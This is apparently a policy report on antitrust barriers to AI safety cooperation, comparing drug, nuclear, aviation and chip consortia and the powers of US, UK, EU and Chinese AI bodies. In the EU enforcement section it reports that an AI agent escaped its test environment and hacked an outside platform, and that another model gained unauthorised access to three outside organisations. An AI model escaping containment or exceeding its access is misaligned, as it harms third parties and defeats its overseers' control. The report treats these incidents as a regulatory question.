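### What could AI developers safely agree on?

AI developers could share test methods on much the same terms as the drug companies. Felstead describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, also has a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. The companies did this without an exemption, so antitrust law evidently does not prevent all cooperation, though it may still affect how far they go. Results from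 an unreleased model would be strategic, current and tied to one company, so they would do badly on all three of ITIF's tests.

Agreements about what to build or release carry more antitrust risk. In June 2025 Dina Kallay, a Justice Department official, warned that the antitrust division was watching for "product-fixing", in which competitors coordinate on features other than price. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About “Product-Fixing” Risk* (2025), she accepted that setting standards often helps competition, but only if the participants do not agree to follow the standard. Under this rule, developers would be fairly safe writing a safety test together, but not promising each other to withhold any model that failed it.

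Felstead examines the antitrust problem through a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for "coordinated pausing". Under this proposal, when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends heavily on how the developers come to pause.

| Version of the proposal | How it would work | Antitrust risk according to Felstead |
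|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test their models and pause after a failure | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when one model fails | Uncertain, though independent tests and objective criteria might earn it the rule of reason |
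| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying the order |

Gatekeeping power would make a legal difference in the case of a pause, because developers would not have to agree on one if a regulator could order it. An institute without that power can only encourage developers to pause. If they all learn at a meeting that the others intend to do so, a plaintiff could use that as evidence of an agreement.

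Plaintiffs made a version of this argument in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to jointly slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

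The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat rivals' unspoken coordination as a violation of section 1, and public replies to an essay are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the companies have to pay for a defence even if they win. If a lawsuit is certain, q rises to 1, and the invented numbers above give an L of $40 million, twice the expected gain of the company that joined in the earlier example.

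Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, since lawyers can defend joint testing far more easily than a joint slowdown. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is closer to Altman. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing routes leave AI companies more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

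### Federal guidance since December 2024

Drug companies no longer have the written guidance they had in 2006. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the agencies' reasons were that the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis.

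The old guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore the general zone, which applied when the participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market. A separate zone covered research projects if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. A group that included all the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both. The zones also never covered agreements that are illegal per se. A project outside the zones was not necessarily illegal, but its lawyers had less to rely on.

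In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, and the FTC acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied with a request for specific guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked the agencies to apply the rule of reason and, where appropriate, safe harbours to joint safety testing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

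New federal guidelines would not bind the states. In comments to the agencies, state attorneys general asked for clearer guidance on information sharing but opposed bright-line safe harbours, preferring to assess each arrangement as a whole (law firm alert, *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*).

Companies with a definite plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Lawrence's *Soft on Crime* discusses a 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies that wanted to exchange information about cybersecurity. The department said it had no plans to object. This is a close precedent for AI developers who want to share information about dangerous weaknesses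 in their models. The letter covers only the department's own intentions, so a state or a private plaintiff can still sue.

Speed matters because AI companies release new models every few months. The antitrust agencies can move quickly when they want to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised in a joint statement to answer companies' questions about health-related projects within seven days. Pillsbury, a law firm, cites the statement as an example of how the agencies used to supplement the guidelines.

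Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey from November, favoured help of this kind. They were asked whether companies that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, and several thought business review letters or advisory opinions would be enough. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition. A respondent who opposed an exemption said the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, which would take the decision away from the companies.

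### Immunity without the power to approve products

Congress has already given officials a way to protect competitors from antitrust law, even if those officials have no power over the competitors' products. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when it finds a threat to national defence or preparedness. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of medical goods during the pandemic.

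The procedure is demanding. The sponsoring agency must have rules for such agreements and give public notice of the meetings where companies draft them. An official chairs the meetings, representatives of the attorney general and the FTC chairman attend, and a full transcript is kept. Interested outsiders may attend unless the subject is sensitive. The attorney general must then certify that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including those under similar state laws, unless they acted in order to break the antitrust laws.

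The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* lacked this kind of formal route. Its existence also weakens the claim that AI safety institutes cannot give companies assurance about antitrust risk because they have no gatekeeping power. A 2012 executive order extends the President's authority to sponsor these agreements to several departments, including Commerce, which houses the US institute. The institute could help run the technical meetings if the secretary and the attorney general were willing.

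The main obstacle is whether they would be willing. Section 708 also requires more of the government than Amodei asked for, since he said that officials would not have to take part in the companies' discussions. It would reduce only L, so a company with nothing to gain from official acceptance of a shared test would still have little reason to join.

Congress could instead write an exemption for AI alone. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September, however, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Trump administration opposed the idea. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies so that they could collaborate. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out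 competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### An antitrust enforcer on the AI task force

Andrew Ferguson dissented when the FTC withdrew the collaboration guidelines in 2024, and he was its chairman when the AI companies' request became public. On 15 September 2026 he said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He is also a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the September accord, the voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and six AI companies. In December he attended the meeting at which the companies agreed on deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

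This gives the companies more antitrust reassurance than drug companies got from the FDA, which does not enforce competition law. The FTC would look odd suing over commitments its own chairman had helped arrange. The Justice Department might hesitate as well, because both agencies now answer to the White House. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the department already was.

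The commitments themselves seem to carry little legal risk, because each company promised steps such as hiring an outside auditor, and none of the deadlines limits what a company may develop or sell. If the task force's meetings turned to slowing down or delaying releases, Ferguson's presence would protect the companies much less. Unless they used a formal route such as section 708, they would be relying on the oil companies' argument from 1940, that officials knew about their conduct and did not object. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue, and private plaintiffs generally have four years, by which time a different administration will be in office.

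## Was the FDA's power over approval the reason the consortia worked?

The FDA's power over approval cannot explain on its own why drug companies began pooling their tests in 2006, because the agency had held it for decades. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show the FDA that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 it has also required them to prove that the drug works and wait for approval before selling it.

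Some of the tests were new. Researchers identified KIM-1, the best of the new kidney markers for tubule damage, only in the late 1990s. But companies had held useful safety data for much longer without sharing them.

### What was new in 2006

The most important change was probably the FDA's offer to accept evidence that companies had produced together, which it made before it had a settled procedure for doing so. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) dates the biomarker qualification programme from 2007, and Congress gave it a statutory framework only in December 2016. The companies that joined the PSTC in 2006 therefore had no formal right to a decision.

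C-Path was also new. Without it, either the FDA or one of the competitors would have had to collect every company's results, and companies had reasons to be wary of both. The legal arrangements were less new, since Congress had eased the antitrust rules for joint research in 1984 and the companies' lawyers could have written a similar contract any time after that. Drug safety was also under unusual public scrutiny, because Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

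These changes came so close together that the PSTC's history cannot show which of them mattered most. Later biomarker projects are a better test, because the FDA had the same power over them.

### The qualification record since then

Approval power alone does not seem to be enough to make rivals pool their evidence, since the FDA has qualified few biomarkers. Collins and colleagues, who work at the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, found that by 1 July 2025 the agency had accepted 61 projects into its biomarker qualification programme and qualified eight biomarkers, the most recent in 2018. Half of the 61 projects had not got past the first of the programme's three stages.

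An applicant submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering the evidence, and finally the full evidence. Collins and colleagues could not work out how long each of the eight biomarkers had taken, because the database gives only the dates the FDA qualified them, but they calculated median times for the earlier steps.

| Step | Who does the work | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter of intent | FDA | 6 months, against a goal of 3 |
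| Preparation of the plan | Applicants | 32 months |
| Review of the plan | FDA | 14 months, at least double the goal |

These medians add up to more than four years before an applicant submits its full evidence, although each comes from a different set of projects. The FDA has become slower to review letters of intent, taking a median of 13.4 months for the 12 projects submitted since it published its final guidance in November 2020.

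The PSTC has experienced the slowdown. In 2007 and 2008, it got a decision on the seven rat tests ten months after sending its first package. C-Path reports that the consortium and its partner submitted a plan for a further set of human kidney markers in September 2022, and that the FDA accepted it more than two years later, in December 2024. At that point, the full evidence had yet to be submitted.

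The pace picked up briefly at the end of 2025, when the agency qualified three biomarkers in November and December, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. They included GLDH, the PSTC's liver marker, and bone mineral density, which companies can now use as a stand-in for fractures when they test osteoporosis drugs. The FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers and 63 projects in development on 1 January. The number of qualified biomarkers was still 11 at the end of July, according to Singh Deo's *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (2026).

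The FDA is responsible for part of the delay. The law sets no deadlines for these reviews, and the programme has no dedicated funding. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, FDA staff told a meeting in December 2025 that projects stall when experts from the agency's divisions are unavailable. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote the 2016 law, said that something "just isn't clicking here".

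The companies' incentives are a deeper problem. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) points to free-riding, and to the older route of getting a biomarker accepted for a single drug, which lets a company keep to its own timetable and protect its proprietary data. Approval power gives companies as much reason to take this private route as the shared one, because a company can often satisfy the FDA on its own.

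Companies also doubt the value of qualification. The Friends of Cancer Research working group, which included staff from Amgen, AstraZeneca and C-Path, reported in 2026 that companies were unsure, despite the FDA's early assurances, whether reviewers would rely on a qualified marker without asking for more evidence. An accepted test may be as valuable as ever, but companies have less confidence that joining a consortium will get them one.

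Some of the obstacles are outside the FDA's control. Companies consulted for the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) mentioned data ownership, legal agreements, patient consent and competition. The science is also hard, particularly for markers meant to show that a drug works. Such markers could shorten trials and so should be worth a lot to companies, yet they made up only five of the 61 projects, and their plans took a median of 47 months to prepare.

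The number of qualified biomarkers is an imperfect measure of cooperation, since companies can share data without finishing an application. But it shows that approval power does not reliably produce accepted, shared tests. In the kidney case, the FDA also gave the project frequent attention and ran some of the experiments itself.

### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear utilities have shared safety information since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which cannot license or close a reactor. They founded it after a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that its membership has always included every company with legal authority to run a commercial nuclear plant in the country.

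INPO sends teams, including engineers borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant against standards that the industry helps write. The plant gets a confidential report and a numerical grade. Members also share reports of equipment failures and operating problems with one another, but not cost or power marketing data. They may not use what they learn for commercial advantage.

If a member company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never done so. Suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's reports. INPO therefore gets some of its influence from a decision that another organisation makes and INPO's members care about.

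In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant was above 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of its work from the effects of new regulations or the utilities' wish to sell more power.

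Independent assessments mostly credit INPO with part of the improvement. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The economists Wolak and Taylor cite its monitoring and incentives as one reason the nuclear industry manages risk better than the financial sector. But Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argued that INPO had "failed repeatedly", citing plants including Millstone in Connecticut and Salem in New Jersey.

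The utilities cooperated mainly because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. Rees's book-length study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea. Drug companies are much less exposed to their rivals' mistakes, since patients do not usually stop taking one firm's drug because another firm's drug caused kidney damage. INPO members also save money by sharing. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

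INPO is an imperfect example of cooperation without a gatekeeper, however, because every plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects and leaves much of the oversight of training to INPO. Ellis, a former INPO president, included insurance rates and independence from the regulator among five reasons for INPO's success, but not the regulator's power, perhaps because insiders take the licence for granted.

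New reactor companies provide a rough test of how much the regulator matters. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing what oversight the NRC would create for small commercial reactors. But many of these firms are years away from producing electricity, so they may have had no need to join yet. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

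### Airlines

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) also followed a crisis. After fatal crashes in 1996, a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry formed the team that year. Like the FDA, the FAA had already held its powers over the industry for decades.

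CAST looks for dangers in data from across the industry and proposes remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100 of these remedies, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). A related programme pools safety data, much of it volunteered, from operators that account for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations.

Pooled data helped CAST address false alarms in the system that warns airline pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Pilots were starting to ignore the warnings. Analysts used the shared data to find out what caused the false alarms, and CAST developed two remedies. Reports of false alarms then fell.

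The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so CAST's own share is unknown.

The FAA backs the voluntary work with its regulatory power. Its inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified and may increase their surveillance if it has not. The agency can also revoke an airline's right to operate. But the FAA had to limit its use of that power to get the information. In the late 1990s it began to let pilots, mechanics and others report honest mistakes without punishment. Merck's Frank Sistare had described a similar fear among drug companies. A regulator's power over a company can therefore discourage it from sharing information, unless the regulator promises to limit how it uses what it learns.

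Sharing data does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. FAA data showed 4,067 occasions since January 2018 when planes and helicopters on two nearby routes had come within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 within 500 feet. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the FAA and the Army had failed to share and analyse data proactively enough to spot the risk. The problem lay with the regulator and the Army, not with the airlines' cooperation.

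### Computer chips

Rival chip makers pooled their research even though no regulator could block their products. In 1987 fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech with the Defense Department, which paid about half of its early budget. The companies were losing sales to Japanese competitors and wanted better ways to manufacture chips.

Sematech's members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing secrets, so the consortium soon concentrated on helping suppliers improve the machines that all the members bought. Each member got better equipment without revealing how it made its own chips. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later compared members with other American chip makers and estimated that joining led members to spend less on their own research, which suggests that they had stopped duplicating one another's work.

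Sematech was one of several reasons American companies regained market share in the early 1990s. Another was that Japanese firms faced new competition from South Korea. Sematech also worked on cost and quality rather than safety. A company that shares safety findings may reveal that its product is dangerous, a risk it doesn't run when it shares advice about a supplier's machines. Sematech therefore shows that public money and a foreign competitor can bring rivals together, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so for safety work.

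### AI developers

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for AI from the nuclear and aviation cases. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can do important work, and address their advice partly to the Frontier Model Forum. However, unlike the Forum's members, nuclear utilities and airlines share information under a regulator that can shut them down.

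Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, less than a week after promising the White House voluntary safety measures. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The members exchange this information in private, so outsiders cannot tell how much they share or whether a developer has changed a model because of it. There is not yet any measure of the Forum's results comparable to the nuclear industry's shutdown figures.

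OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings in August. Each company loosened some of its safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

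By publishing unflattering results about each other's products, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the drug companies, which in 2006 mostly tested substances already known to be toxic. But they took a smaller step in another respect, because each kept control of its own tests and ran them on models already on sale, whereas the PSTC's members handed over their tests for others to try. Two companies also don't need a neutral host, and they can stop whenever they like.

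Neither AI example is entirely free of government influence. A developer may cooperate because it expects regulation and hopes to shape or delay it, and the Forum's timing fits that explanation. If so, a credible prospect of gatekeeping power could produce some of the cooperation that the power itself would, but only while companies believe the government might get that power.

### Which conditions the cases support

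| Case | Could an authority keep the product off the market? | Did an authority use the shared results? | Standing host | What members could gain apart from official acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tests, 2006–2008 | Yes, the FDA | Yes | C-Path | Access to rivals' methods, a head start |
| Later biomarkers | Yes, the FDA | Yes, but slowly | Varies | Often little that a company could not get alone |
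| Nuclear plants | Yes, the NRC | Partly | INPO | Insurance, fewer shutdowns, protection from a rival's accident |
| Airlines | Yes, the FAA | Yes, in inspections | CAST | Fewer crashes |
| Computer chips | No | No | Sematech | Better machines, public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests | No | No formal use | None | An outside check on their own models |

A benefit that a company cannot easily get by staying out is the only condition that looks necessary in every case. Approval power is one way to create that benefit, but a shared threat or government money can also do so. The consortia worked less well on the later biomarkers, where the benefit was weak, even though the FDA's power was as strong as ever.

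Approval power is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for rivals to cooperate. It was still very helpful in the drug case, and may have been indispensable, because a kidney test has little commercial value except as evidence for a regulator. INPO and CAST relied less on official acceptance because their members benefited directly from avoiding accidents. A neutral host seems to help once more than a few companies are involved, and all the larger groups had one.

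The cases don't show whether rivals will keep sharing safety information for decades when no authority can stop their products. The two long-running safety groups outside the drug industry both worked under a licensing regulator, and the one long-running group without a regulator was not mainly about safety. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found self-governance efforts to be rare and identified only six that were relevant to AI and reasonably well documented. People also write books about the groups that succeed, while an industry that talked about cooperating and gave up may leave no record.

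## What can the AI safety institutes order companies to do?

The American and British institutes have no legal power to order AI companies to do anything. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents, inspect models and have them withdrawn from the European market, but companies do not need its approval before a release. China requires companies to pass an official check before they launch a chatbot to the public, but the internet regulator runs that check, and the country's AI safety institute has no formal power over it.

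The table shows the legal position in December 2026. "No" means that the body needs the company's consent, which the company may well give.

| Body | Demand documents | Demand access to a model | Delay a release | Withdraw a model | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute (CAISSI) | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office, with the European Commission | Yes | Yes, including source code | Cannot withhold approval, but can restrict availability | Yes | Yes |
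| China's internet regulator | Yes | Yes, during inspections | Yes, for services to the public | Yes, by suspending the service | Yes, mostly under other laws |
| China's AI safety institute | No | No | No | No | No |

### The US institute

The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023, the same week Britain announced its own, and placed it in NIST, which is not a regulator. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name. The change to CAISSI probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

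The institute apparently has no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a bill by the Republican senator Todd Young that would write the institute into law. Unless such a law passes, a commerce secretary can reshape the institute without asking Congress. Young's bill would only have the institute develop voluntary testing standards. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic co-sponsor, went further in October, proposing that NIST set safety standards for frontier models and that the government and outside groups test the models continuously. Her plan has no legislative text yet, and an aide said the enforcement mechanism was still to be worked out.

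NIST said in May that Lutnick has made the institute the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. That is close to a convener's role, but the institute tests only what developers agree to hand over. The US government restricted some model releases in 2026, but the institute has no authority of its own to do so.

The institute also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as the institute's acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

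The White House has been taking closer control. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior institute officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. The institute's informal reporting to a White House office became public in November, when two former government officials described it anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the institute more money.

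The US institute has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This matters for cooperation between companies because developers cannot learn which tests the institute trusts if it does not publish its results. The FDA published its decision on the kidney tests, so any drug company could see which markers the agency accepted and for what use.

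### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of around $80 million a year, so the institute can do much more testing than its American counterpart.

The Labour government has promised to change this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, it said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government had not published the bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority in March 2025, but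 such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

Kyle's plan would have separated the institute's work from politics and helped with testing more than with convening. The American institute, by contrast, has moved closer to the White House.

Other British bodies have binding powers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots. But that law is about illegal and harmful content, and Ofcom does not use the institute's tests to decide whether a company may release a model.

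### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It counts as an AI safety institute because it evaluates frontier models, and the EU belongs to the same international network as the American, British and Japanese institutes. Unlike them, it enforces a law, the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

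The Commission publishes the Act article by article, and four articles contain the main powers:

- The Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to check that it is obeying the Act (European Commission's *Article 91*).
- If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model for this, including its source code (European Commission's *Article 92*).
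- The Commission can ask a developer to obey the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission's *Article 93*).
- It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, or refuses any of these requests, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*).

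The third article uses the word "request", but the threat of a fine makes the request binding in practice. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the limit would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

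If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies can make commitments to settle without a formal finding against them. Each company makes its own commitments, so the procedure does not by itself bring competitors together.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains. The Commission's 27 July 2026 version of the Act shows no changes to the four articles above.

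The Commission has been drafting the procedure for using these powers. One draft would let its staff inspect the computers that run a model and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training (MLex, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*). Under another, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

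The AI Office is larger than the US institute but small for its work. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports a Commission official's statement that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to add 38 posts in 2027 if the EU budget allows. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

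### How the EU has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers whose models could pose systemic risks got extra questions (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

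Some of the questions concerned AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

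These incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question about models that escape testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue either way about whether this applies to an agent that a company meant to keep in a laboratory. The Commission can also argue that some duties begin before release, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

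On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the only formal steps reported so far are requests for information, and the Commission calls informal dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" in its answers to common questions. In late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

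Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not go further. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. American politics may make the Commission more cautious, since the companies with the most to lose are American. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

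### Why acting after release is different from approving before it

A drug company loses sales each month it waits for FDA approval. Under the AI Act, a developer that has met its duties can release a model without waiting for approval. The Commission has to find a problem, gather evidence and justify any measure it takes. The company keeps earning money from the model in the meantime, so delay hurts the regulator rather than the company.

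The FDA's control also begins earlier. Before first testing a new drug in people, a company must notify the agency and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. The EU has no comparable power to stop a developer from testing an AI agent, although an agent can harm outsiders during a test, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

This difference affects V, the value of official acceptance in the joining condition. Suppose a developer's model would earn $20 million a week (an invented figure), and the developer could help rivals create a shared safety test.

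- If the regulator must approve the model before release, and an accepted test would shorten its review by five weeks, then V = 5 × $20 million = $100 million.
- If the regulator can only withdraw the model afterwards, an accepted test might lower the chance of withdrawal from 2 percent to 1 percent. If withdrawal would cost the company $1 billion, then V = 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that joining raises the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points and costs $10 million. The expected gain is $40 million in the first case and $4 million in the second, so the developer joins only in the first.

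A regulator that acts after release can still create a strong incentive if companies expect it to act. In the example, V would also be $100 million if the accepted test lowered the chance of withdrawal by ten percentage points. The Commission's readiness to use its powers therefore matters as much for cooperation as the powers themselves. A developer that has only received questions may reasonably think the chance of withdrawal is close to zero.

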